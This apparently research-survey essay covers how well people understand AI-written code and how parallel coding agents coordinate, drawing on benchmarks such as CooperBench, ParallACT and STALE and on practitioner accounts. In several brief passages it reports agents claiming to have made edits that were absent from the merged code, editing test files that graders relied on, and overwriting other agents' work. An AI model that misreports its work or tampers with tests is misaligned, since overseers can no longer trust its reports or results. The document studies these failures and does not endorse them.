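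Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, says that language models have no theory in Ryle's sense and can't replace human programmers, though he concedes he is arguing from authority. *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) gives a fuller argument. Ryle thought practical knowledge can't be reduced to rules, so the code can't contain the thinking that produced it. A newcomer who reads the code can build a working model of the program, but that model isn't the original theory.

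On the other side, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that anyone can watch agents build theories by reading their logs, where they guess how a system works, test the guess and revise it. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million-line program without doing this. In another post, quoted in *In defense of understanding the theory of the program*, he calls Naur "dead wrong" about dead programs, because engineers at large companies revive them all the time. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses Naur's argument. Since agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in code, where a machine can inspect and run it.

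The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one denies that a reader can recover the original theory, while the other claims only that a reader can form a new one good enough for changing the program. For design intent, the new theory is good enough if it leads to the same decisions as the original. An agent that rereads the shop's code can learn that `set_price` clears the cache, and can guess that the database is slow. It can't learn that the shop has promised its customers that sales start exactly at midnight, unless somebody wrote this down. The rewrites of Bun and of GitHub's agent software don't settle whether agents can form a good enough theory on their own, because engineers who knew the products supervised the work.

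Goedecke accepts part of Naur's case. He thinks the real weakness of agents is that they can't keep a theory they have built, so they have to start from scratch each time. A person who stays with the product for years has a practical advantage here, but it would shrink if agents gained lasting memories, which Goedecke expects to be the next big advance.

### How well people understand code that AI wrote

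People can only hold the theory if they still acquire it. They used to do so largely by writing the code.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find faults in code when they write less of it themselves. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one small Java method alone, wrote another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third method. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods and asked the participants to find them.

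| Who wrote the code | Faults found | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| The participant with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Somebody else | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood generated code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Using the model cut their average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, while the search took half a minute longer. This net saving may not hold for larger tasks or later searches, because the tasks were tiny and the search took place in the same session. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called that "a problem for my future self."

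The loss was larger in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a study that used an actual coding agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better, but worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting games. In ordinary work, they could have asked the agent to add the features, so the test matters most for jobs that an agent can't finish.

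Experience doesn't guarantee understanding either. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, test results and understanding matched. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. Ten people are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but passing tests don't prove that anyone understands the code.

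In all three studies, each person worked with one AI system at a time. Someone directing ten agents has less time for each, so I expect a larger loss of understanding.

Practitioners call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt". In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) define it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. They reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources, and found repeated warnings that the gap can widen unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. The review shows what practitioners worry about but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

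Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from "intent debt", the loss of written goals and reasons that people and agents both need. Decision records can reduce intent debt, but they reduce cognitive debt only if people read them.

### Directing several agents at once

In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 researchers, interns, engineers and managers at their own organisation who run agents in parallel (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Most ran two to four sessions at a time, usually because they didn't want to sit idle while one agent worked.

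The developers had trouble keeping track of their agents. Agents stopped to ask questions that nobody noticed. One developer couldn't remember or find what they had told an agent in another window. Another let agents work on overlapping tasks in one repository, and reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. To cope, the developers planned which tasks could run together, isolated the sessions from each other, kept logs, arranged their screens so they could see every agent, and decided which one needed attention next.

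The tool ParallelPilot supports these five practices. It warns users when tasks will touch the same files or depend on each other's results, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot in August with 16 developers, most of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets on one small application with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six tickets on a different application without it. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and application.

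| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent", out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

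Participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and became much better at noticing when an agent needed them. But the small gains in redirecting agents and feeling in control were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, and participants rated themselves on both measures. They also didn't have to review or merge code, so the extra tickets are weak evidence about the quality of the design.

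Participants' comments suggest why control didn't improve along with speed. Without the dashboard, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which kept the work fresh in their minds. With it, they did this less often, which one participant described as "giving up my internal representation". In Naur's terms, they were doing less of the work that had helped them build a theory.

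### Three people and their agents

Several people have described directing agents on real products. Each account covers one case and was written by someone pleased enough with the results to publish them.

In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (October 2026), Oliver Zehentleitner describes building a research assistant that uses a user's documents to answer questions. The project took 78 hours from first commit to handover, and he worked for 20 to 24 of them. Six agents each owned part of the program. A seventh coordinated them, reviewed and merged their changes, and brought him their questions.

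Zehentleitner kept the planning, the main decisions and the final testing. Only he could approve reading or changing real users' data, and the agents couldn't pass his approval on to each other. One agent refused a request from the coordinator because Zehentleitner hadn't approved it in that agent's session. When he used the product himself, he found faults the tests had missed, including a chart drawn from documents he had deselected. He doesn't report running out of attention, but the written reasoning fell behind the code. The agents recorded 300 decisions, and two rounds of maintenance still found gaps. He created the tool that stores those records, so he has an interest in showing that it helps.

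In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Oskar Groth (2026) describes running a Mac software company alone. At first he was the only link between his agents, and he ran out of attention as he copied bug reports between conversations and tried to remember which agent was changing what. Now each product has a coordinating agent, and another agent above these sends him a daily digest of what needs his attention. Agents write the code, and a fresh agent reviews each change. Groth keeps responsibility for "taste, direction, money" and still calls himself the bottleneck. His repositories received 5,001 commits in two weeks, but commit counts exaggerate the increase in work because he used to work for a day or more before committing anything.

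*Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a hiring marketplace where Cate and one other engineer release about 50 pull requests a day. She reviews the specifications for large features, makes the decisions that agents bring to her, and checks each release. One agent hands out the work, and each large feature has its own "product owner" agent that keeps its context. When her attention lapsed, nearly finished tasks stalled and agents' questions got lost in the chat. She now answers the questions from a multiple-choice list. By November, she had still not solved the problem of having started too many large features at once.

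### Whether attention can keep pace

*The Conductor Developer*, an article on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, calls human attention the new bottleneck. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Someone with three agents would have to read at least 19 times faster than normal to follow everything they wrote. Much of that output is logs that nobody needs to read, but finished changes also arrive too fast for one person to review carefully. Zehentleitner's agents merged over 650 pull requests in 24 hours, which would have left him about two minutes for each even if he had reviewed nonstop. One of Groth's products had 662 merged in five days, and spending five minutes on each would have taken him 11 hours a day.

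Coordination also uses up attention that could go to the design. In *Genie Lessons*, Kent Beck describes using a coordinator, an implementer and a verifier to make a piece of code more readable. He ended up watching the agents, wondering when to interrupt, and remembering information that he thought the system should have stored for him.

Supporters of human control can reply that people need to understand much less than the whole program. Programmers have always relied on libraries and operating systems they don't know in detail, and Goedecke argues that every mental model leaves something out. He runs two or three agents at a time and rejects about 80% of their work after a quick look because it doesn't fit his theory of the system. About half of the rest survives closer review. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise ask only that a team understand enough for its work.

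On this view, people should hold the purpose and the few decisions that would be hard to reverse. Cate's account of moving the marketplace to a new system, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory* (2026), describes one decision that was easy to reverse and one that wasn't. The team abandoned its plan to run the program on Amazon's cloud service and had it working elsewhere in a couple of days, knowing it could move back later. The new data model was a "one-way door", because the old and new systems couldn't run side by side. The team delayed the launch by about a month and spent the time moving the data, cleaning up and making the system more robust.

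Cate could save a lot of time by reviewing only the pull requests with hard-to-reverse decisions. At ten minutes each, reviewing 50 pull requests a day would take her more than eight hours. If only three of them involved such decisions, she would need half an hour.

But somebody has to recognise those three. The shop's cache looked easy to remove when Agent A added it. If fifty later changes rely on fast price lookups, removing it becomes a large job, even though nobody made a major decision. An agent could flag changes to the database or a public interface, since a team can list those in advance. It's harder to flag a small choice that will matter only because of what other agents build on it. Group A's programmers could spot B's bad patches because they knew the compiler in detail. A person who knew only its purpose would probably have accepted them.

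Good module boundaries help, because a decision hidden inside one module stays easy to reverse. Long and colleagues also suggest varying how much detail people see, so that a change to a database's structure gets more attention than a corrected typo. They recommend making it quick to get from the summary to the code and evidence behind it. People would still have to look at the code and evidence often enough to keep their theory up to date.

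A team also has to keep its members' theories in agreement. Beck complains that five agents can work on a program at once but five people can't steer them together. Cate's team has a shared board that groups the agents' questions by who needs to answer them. This gets each question to the right person, but the rest of the team still has to learn what that person decided and why.

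## Whether agents lack information or fail to act on it

When one of Cate's colleagues overlooks a decision, either they never heard about it or they heard and carried on as before. Agents that build incompatible parts can go wrong in the same two ways, and the choice between the six answers depends partly on which is more common. If agents mostly lack information, messages, shared logs and written specifications should solve the problem without anyone in charge. If they mostly have the information but misuse it, sharing more will achieve little, and either someone needs the authority to decide or the work needs a structure that prevents incompatible decisions.

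### How a message can fail

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, split the problem into three parts: whether the form of a message can carry enough information, whether the sender picks the relevant facts, and whether the recipient uses them correctly. In one of their examples, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both accurately report 50%, and they can't tell whether the types match until each names the type it knows.

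The shop's price cache could fail at any of the three points. If agents could report only whether their tests pass, Agent A couldn't tell Agent B that every price change must clear the cache. If A could write freely, it might describe the faster lookups but leave out the rule. And if A stated the rule, B might read it and still change a price in the database without clearing the cache.

Only the last of these is a failure to act on information, and more computing can sometimes fix it. Chu and Shen gave the model Qwen3.5-27B a compressed table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and asked for one of them. It answered 22 of 25 such questions correctly, and all 25 when allowed eight times as much reasoning. But these are small artificial puzzles, and looking up an entry is much easier than fitting new code around somebody else's.

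### Two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench*, released in January 2026, looks for these failures in real programs. It has 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same version of a library. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy, but it can message its partner at any time. The harness puts each message into the recipient's next prompt. An automatic merge then combines the copies, and a small model resolves trivial textual conflicts. The pair succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

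The leading models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on only about 25% of the tasks when agents worked in pairs, compared with nearly half when a single agent was assigned both features.

The paper gives two figures for this loss. Its abstract puts success 30% lower on average, while the main text puts it around 50% lower for the leading models. Part of the difference is that the average includes two weaker Qwen models, which had less to lose. But the published counts don't produce 30% either. Across all five models, single agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs 558 times, a relative loss of

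1 − 558/1,039 ≈ 46%.

The success rate fell by about 15 percentage points, from 32% to 17%. The researchers also calculated the relative loss with equal weight for each level of difficulty, which gives 41%. Overall, working in pairs reduced the agents' successes by a little under half. The researchers describe the loss in similar terms to Stanford HAI.

They also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were clearly easier than most, since pairs did so well on them. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought another feature. If features succeed or fail independently, the pairs' 68.6% implies a success rate of about 83% per feature, and all four features would work about 47% of the time. The actual 30% is well below that, which suggests that the extra agents interfered with each other.

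### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

The messages did prevent some textual conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs that could exchange messages succeeded on 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 13.9% for pairs that couldn't. But once the automatic tools had resolved the remaining textual conflicts, both groups succeeded on 27.9%. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, largely to avoid conflicts that software could resolve. None of the five models succeeded significantly more often with messages than without.

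*CooperBench* explains this by distinguishing agreement on where each agent will edit, which prevents textual conflicts, from agreement on what the code should do, which prevents semantic conflicts. Agents were fairly good at agreeing where to edit. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents also mentioned more file names and line numbers in runs without conflicts. A pair can exchange all of this without discussing how either feature should behave.

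In one task, the agents each had to add an option to a function in Jinja, a library for filling in templates. The function groups items, such as users by city. In simplified form, a version with both options would begin like this:

```python
def groupby(items, attribute, default=None,
            case_sensitive=False,    # Agent 1's option
            reverse=False):          # Agent 2's option
```

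With `case_sensitive=False`, users in "CA" and "ca" end up in the same group. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and in what order. Agent 2 nevertheless added both options to its own copy and told Agent 1 that the default for `case_sensitive` was `True`. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

The researchers think one clear message about the default would have prevented this. But Agent 1 had already mentioned that the option should match the library's sorting function, which ignores case, and neither agent checked that the other had understood.

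The instructions may also have steered the agents towards agreeing on where to edit instead of how their code should work. The instructions told agents to prevent any merge conflicts and repeatedly asked for exact line ranges. Apart from a request that agents share their approach early, they didn't mention agreeing on names, defaults or behaviour. The researchers found that rewording the instructions helped only slightly, but their changes were largely about avoiding overlapping edits.

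### Why the pairs failed

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each one a main cause.

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard what its partner was doing but worked as if it weren't happening |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to exchange plans, questions or answers |

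In one expectation failure, an agent announced where it would insert a set of shared filters, and its partner worked as though that code wouldn't exist. In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check wasn't in the merged program. In one communication failure, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

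By this count, a failure to exchange information explains only about a quarter of the cases, though with 50 runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. Broken promises are also hard to assign to either side of the dispute. The agent that broke its promise had all the information it needed, but it left its partner with false information that the partner couldn't check, because neither could see the other's copy.

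The researchers suspect that training contributes to expectation failures by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify. This distrust is sensible when a user might be misleading them, but agents working together have to trust work they can't see. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the remedies they propose. Stanford HAI reports that they want developers to train models for teamwork and give agents ways to verify each other's commitments.

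Other studies find that teams misuse information they have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 456 runs with communication failures. Agents ignored evidence or accepted weak reasoning in 156 of them, and failed to pass on something relevant in only 29. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which each agent holds some of the facts. Groups that collectively had enough information still settled on wrong answers, and larger or generally stronger models weren't reliably better.

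*Silo-Bench* (2026) shows how the two explanations can overlap. Its agents each held part of the data for a calculation, and their most common failure, at 37.2%, was answering too early. In a group of 100, one agent answered after contacting 28 others, so it lacked information only because it had stopped asking for it.

### When two requests need the same code

The agents in *CooperBench* knew they were partners. In ParallACT, a November 2026 benchmark from Mediratta and colleagues, the agents working on each of the 155 pairs of requests may not know about each other. To make the contradictory requests a fair test, the researchers kept a pair only if a solution to each request worked alone, the two solutions failed when combined, and a third solution satisfied both requests.

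One such pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. The first request is to reject reserved words such as `True` and letters outside the basic English alphabet. The second is to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests when one agent had them both or whenever two agents took turns. It failed in every arrangement where the agents worked at the same time. When they didn't know about each other, one agent replaced the body of the function while the other added its option to the old body, and each version passed its own tests.

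The table gives the joint success of Claude Opus 4.8. The last column shows the cost on contradictory requests as a multiple of the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.0 |
| An orchestrator with two helpers | 58% | 77% | 1.6 |
| One hand-off from the first agent to the second | 54% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Parallel, with the partner's request revealed | 56% | 83% | 2.7 |
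| Parallel, with the best message system | 32% | 77% | 2.2 |
| Parallel and unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.2 |

The fourth row is the best evidence that agents lack information. Agents working in parallel lost 46 points when their requests contradicted each other, and showing them their partner's request recovered 40 of those points. The best message system recovered only 16, although the agents could have used it to send each other their full requests.

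However, the researchers changed more than the information. They also told agents that received the partner's request that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards. They instructed these agents to solve the requests jointly and gave them a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply. The ordinary message instructions included none of this, so some of the gain may have come from having a common goal. In the six other combinations of model and harness tested, agents shown the partner's request still did worse on average than a single agent on contradictory requests, at 48% compared with 60%.

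The best message system came within nine points of the single agent on complementary requests, where agents only need to exchange details such as a name or a data format. On contradictory requests, the gap was still 30 points.

### Messages that agents read too late

Mediratta and colleagues read the agents' conversations to see why messages helped so little. Nearly all the conversations were two-way, and most agents sent their first message before editing anything. But about a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21% to 23% of all messages before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. An agent had to run a command to see its messages, and most agents did this mainly at the start and end of their work.

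An agent in this position has access to the information but doesn't have it when it decides, and a better harness can correct that. When Xia and colleagues gave an agent an accurate description of the other change before it began, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs. The other change was already final, though, so only one side had to adapt.

Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRadio*, tested the timing of messages. Teams of four agents answered 124 difficult questions about large programs, which they could run but not edit. In one version, an agent had to stop working to listen, so the agents stayed silent while they investigated. In the other, a background process showed agents new messages between steps. The background process raised the share of questions answered completely from 51.6% to 62.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, and by 11.3 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It helped most with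 questions that involved several parts of the program.

Immediate delivery isn't always enough, because the harness in *CooperBench* delivered messages immediately and they still didn't raise success. The older models may explain this, but so may the task. A discovery about a program can improve the team's answer whichever agent made it, while two edits to the same function work together only if one agent defers to the other.

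### Who gives way

Agreement didn't reliably prevent conflicts either. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, agents given contradictory requests reached a concrete agreement on names, the form of the data, or who would edit what in 59% of conversations. Of the runs with such an agreement, 61% still ended in a textual merge conflict. In some, both agents wrote the design they had agreed on, but with different variable names or quotation marks. In others, each agent left the merging to the other or avoided the contested code.

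*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) gives an example of why identical agents find it hard to coordinate a fix. Two neighbouring parts of a program both applied the same coupon. Suppose a lamp costs 100 and the coupon takes off 20%. The customer should pay 80, but pays 64 because the discount applies twice. If both agents see the fault and each sensibly removes its own discount, the customer pays 100. Even with the same correct information, the agents need a rule for which of them should act.

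This kind of conflict occurred in 11 runs. Two methods that checked repairs before merging them solved all 11. Of two simpler methods without the stricter checks, one solved none and the other solved one, in which a new set of agents happened to remove only one copy of the repeated step.

Agents can also choose an owner themselves. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents their partner's request, the agents assigned an owner to the contested code in 85% of the conversations about contradictory requests. Textual conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to fewer than a fifth. Runs in which the agents named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

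That comparison is weak evidence that naming an owner helps. Across the 48 conversations, the percentages correspond to about 25 successes in 41 with an owner and 2 in 7 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents also decided for themselves whether to name an owner, and they may have done so more often when the requests were easier to combine. The fall in textual conflicts is better evidence, although the new instructions may have contributed to it. An experiment that assigned owners at random would test the effect of ownership directly.

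### Why edit history led to more overwriting

In Mediratta and colleagues' hand-off experiments, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. Agents that could also see the history of edits overwrote more, removing at least half of the lines from the previous turn in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% without the history. The researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve their predecessors' work.

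Agents that took several turns also reversed each other's work. In 39% of those runs, one agent removed code and the other put it back on its next turn, compared with 15% without the history. Git made this easy because an agent could restore its earlier version with one command.

The transcripts suggest a reason. When agents saw that another agent had just made a change, they often took it for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it. When they couldn't see the change history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it. In the shop, an agent asked to add bulk updates might see that another agent had recently changed `set_price`, decide that the other agent had misunderstood the request, and undo the change along with the cache.

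The instructions made this mistake more likely. They described the history as a record of what an earlier agent had changed and why, but left out that the earlier work served a different request. The second agent had more information about the edits but lacked their purpose, which was the most important part of the design intent. A note such as "added for the request to speed up price lookups" might have prevented the confusion, but the researchers didn't test one.

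The overwriting damaged the final result less than might be expected. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory requests was 54% without the history and 50% with it, a difference that could be chance. Across the six other combinations of model and harness, the success rate averaged 60% without the history and 53% with it.

### What newer models do better

The two benchmarks offer a rough view of progress during 2026. *CooperBench* found conversations full of vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages. Mediratta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 agents discussed the part of the code where their tasks met in 88% of conversations about contradictory requests and 76% of those about complementary ones. The older agents often broke their promises, whereas the newer ones often tried to keep them but failed.

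Newer agents therefore seem better at choosing what to tell each other. They have improved less at reading messages in time and at turning an agreement into code that fits together. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks have different tasks and instructions, and one delivers messages automatically while the other makes agents check for them. Running a current model on the 652 older tasks would give a clearer answer.

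Recent agents can coordinate well outside software. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested them on cooperative games. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, two copies of an agent scored up to 21.93 points. The best earlier result for language models was 17.5, from a system with special support for the game. Purpose-built Hanabi systems still scored higher when paired with copies of themselves. Both players in these games act on one shared state, whereas two agents on separate copies of a program can each make hundreds of edits before either sees the other's changes.

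### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these coding results come from pairs of agents. The groups of three and four attempted only 46 tasks, and there is no comparable test of a hundred agents with conflicting requests. A larger group might find it harder to agree on an owner, or some of its agents might specialise in resolving conflicts, as some did in Agensh.

The tasks in *CooperBench* are also small. The average feature changes 52 lines in 1.4 files, and the researchers kept the features compact so that coordination would be the main difficulty. Every task adds to an existing repository, where earlier programmers made most of the design decisions. Agents that start a new product have more to agree on and less code to guide them.

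Both teams chose tasks that were likely to conflict. In 77.3% of the *CooperBench* tasks, the researchers' own solutions conflicted, and Mediratta and colleagues discarded any contradictory pair whose solutions could simply be merged. The failure rates therefore don't show how often tasks conflict, only what happens when they do. The agents also couldn't repair the merged program, although real teams usually run it and fix what fails. Both studies defined success as passing tests, so they didn't measure whether the combined design had conceptual integrity.

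### What the results mean for the six answers

The view that one agent should make all the design decisions has the most direct support, because a single agent did better than parallel agents in both benchmarks. But the hand-off results suggest that much of the benefit comes from writing in sequence. In the six other combinations that Mediratta and colleagues tested, one hand-off did as well as one agent on contradictory requests, at 60%. More turns didn't help and nearly doubled the cost. The hand-off result fits Cognition's later advice to let several agents contribute while only one writes at a time.

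Putting more work into one context can also make results worse. *WideSWE* (2026) compared a single run that changed several repositories with separate runs for each repository. The single run completed more of the new features (43% compared with 32%) but fewer of the bug fixes (34% compared with 45%). The difference in bug fixes amounts to only three tasks out of 29.

In a hierarchy of planners, the orchestrator's results depend on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator nearly matched a single agent on contradictory requests. With the other models, it averaged 46% on contradictory requests and 59% on complementary ones, compared with 60% and 72% for a single agent.

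Dividing the work by architecture gives each part of the code an owner, which should prevent the double coupon and its double repair. When two requests need the same function, this only helps if the harness gives both to the function's owner. In 15% of the runs where agents knew their partner's request, they arranged this themselves, with one agent doing both tasks while the other withdrew.

Tests are much less useful when each agent has only its own. Mediratta and colleagues gave parallel agents requests that contradicted each other, along with tests for each agent's own request, and 98% of the changes on each side passed those tests. Only 38% of the combined programs satisfied both requests, whereas a single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%. For tests to convey the design, they have to cover the requests together and run on the merged code, so someone has to know that both requests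 exist.

AECP's gain over free messages suggests that specifications help more when the harness enforces them. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a similar system, STORM, whose agents share one workspace. STORM rejects an edit if the agent's view of the code is out of date, and has agents leave comments explaining the intent behind their code. This addresses both late information and missing reasons, but an up-to-date agent could still make a poor choice.

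The results are evidence against self-organising agents relying on messages alone, but weaker evidence against fuller systems such as Agensh. Some pairs in *CooperBench* organised themselves well by confirming who would do which part, dividing a file by exact line numbers, or offering a partner two complete plans to choose from. This was rare, but it shows that agents can create some of the structure they need. The edit-history result suggests that a claim should include the reason for a change as well as the files it affects.

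Neither benchmark tested human control, since the agents had nobody to ask. A person could have settled the default in the Jinja task in one sentence, if an agent had recognised that it should ask. The researchers had also checked that the contradictory requests always had a solution that satisfied both people. When two real requests can't both be met, the agents can't determine which person should give way, even with better messages or a named owner.

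## How often parallel agents break each other's work in practice

The right amount of coordination depends on how often ordinary tasks conflict, which benchmarks such as *CooperBench* don't measure. If one pair of changes in five failed together, even an expensive coordinator might be worth using, but if only one in a thousand did, running the tests after each merge might be enough.

### Counting failures that only the combination causes

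STALE, the benchmark that Xia and colleagues introduce with the cached price, tries to isolate these failures. It runs one set of tests on each patch (a set of edits) alone and on the two patches combined. The interference count is the number of tests that fail only in the combination:

|*M* − (*A* ∪ *B*)|,

where *M* is the set of tests that fail on the merged program, and *A* and *B* are the sets that fail with each patch alone. Suppose tests 3, 7 and 8 fail after the merge, and test 3 also fails with Agent A's patch alone. The count is then 2. One fault can make several tests fail, so Xia and colleagues also record simply whether the count is above zero.

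The first grading procedure produced many false cases of interference. It ran each patch on only its own task's tests, but ran the merged program on both tasks' tests. If a patch on its own broke one of the other task's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could prevent the graders from applying the hidden tests consistently. The corrected procedure discards those edits and runs the full set of tests on every version.

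### One run in 834, and 105 in 108

Xia and colleagues applied the corrected count to Django, a Python web framework. They started with 685 merged pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that changed at least one file in common. They kept the 417 pairs in which both tasks could start from the same version of Django and the human solutions merged cleanly. Agents then did the two tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, and in that run a single test failed.

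The constructed tasks gave almost the opposite result. Xia and colleagues took 12 of Django's small helper functions and wrote scripts that renamed each one, gave it a new required input, or changed the form of its result. Working from the original version, GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that used the helper. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called `phone2numeric`, while the script renamed the helper `phone_to_numeric`. The two changes merged without conflict, but the program failed because the old name no longer existed. Interference of this kind occurred in 105 of 108 runs.

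The accurate message prevented the failure in 89 of the 108 runs, including all 36 where the form of the result had changed. Agents had more trouble with a new required input, because they sometimes edited the helper themselves and caused a textual conflict. Xia and colleagues didn't test messages that agents write in the middle of their work.

STALE found interference on most of the constructed tasks, but not on most of the reviewed Django changes. Mediratta and colleagues omit this distinction when they say it found interference on most tasks.

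### Why neither figure is the real rate

The rate of one in 834 is probably too low for unreviewed work. Contributors and reviewers could make each Django pull request fit with other changes before it was merged, so the project's history contains few unresolved clashes. Selecting the pairs removed more of these clashes. In a representative batch, about 36% of candidate pairs were excluded because their human solutions conflicted textually, and these pairs were probably among the most closely connected.

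The formula may also miss cases. A test of B's new feature fails with A's patch alone because A's copy doesn't have the feature. Taken literally, the formula excludes that test even if it passes with B's patch and fails after the merge. The paper's own opening example would score zero, because any test that catches the shop's stale lamp price has to call `set_many_prices`, which doesn't exist in A's copy. On the constructed tasks, Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a run if the agent's function worked alone and failed after the merge. They also found that the human solutions to the Django tasks passed their tests when combined, which is separate evidence that the tasks were compatible, but not that the agents' solutions were.

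The constructed tasks can't measure frequency because every script made a breaking change and every agent had to use the function that changed. The 97% failure rate applies only when both conditions hold. In ordinary work, the rate is roughly

share of pairs with such a dependency × chance that the dependency causes a failure,

and the constructed tasks measure only the second factor. If 1% of pairs had such a dependency, about 1% would fail. Xia and colleagues think that finding the real rate would require records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it. Pugachev's CodeCRDT trials are work of that kind, but they didn't produce a reliable rate.

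It is also unclear whether an agent in charge of merging would notice the clashes. For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real programs. Some conflicted, some depended on others, and some worked only as a group. A combination could pass the public tests and still fail hidden checks. Six models had to decide which pull requests to merge and in what order, and only 8 of their 324 runs handled the whole queue correctly. Xiong and colleagues designed the mix of conflicts and dependencies and warn that it doesn't reflect how common these are in real projects.

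### Conflicts and duplicates in real pull requests

Agents' pull requests to public projects are a less selective record. Textual conflicts are the easiest kind to count, because Git can replay a merge without running the program. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, merged 107,026 agent-written pull requests with the main versions of their projects. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, replayed 5,936 pairs of accepted pull requests that had changed the same source file. The table compares both studies' results with those of Xu and colleagues.

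| What the researchers merged | Textual conflicts | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Two pull requests open at once, from the same make of agent | 19.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| Two pull requests open at once, from different makes of agent | 41.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Two accepted pull requests that changed the same source file | 21.1% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| An unmerged pull request and the project's main version | 27.7% | Ogenrwot and Businge |

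Ogenrwot and Businge left out pull requests that projects had merged, so the last figure isn't a rate for agents' pull requests in general. The 29,609 conflicts they found are about 3% of the 932,791 pull requests in the collection they started from, so the overall rate is at least that high. Some of the conflicts must have come from people's changes to the main version.

When Subramanian and colleagues compared both kinds of agent pair within the same 60 projects, the rates were 28% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). The higher overall rate for different makes of agent therefore may not mean that agents from different companies work together badly.

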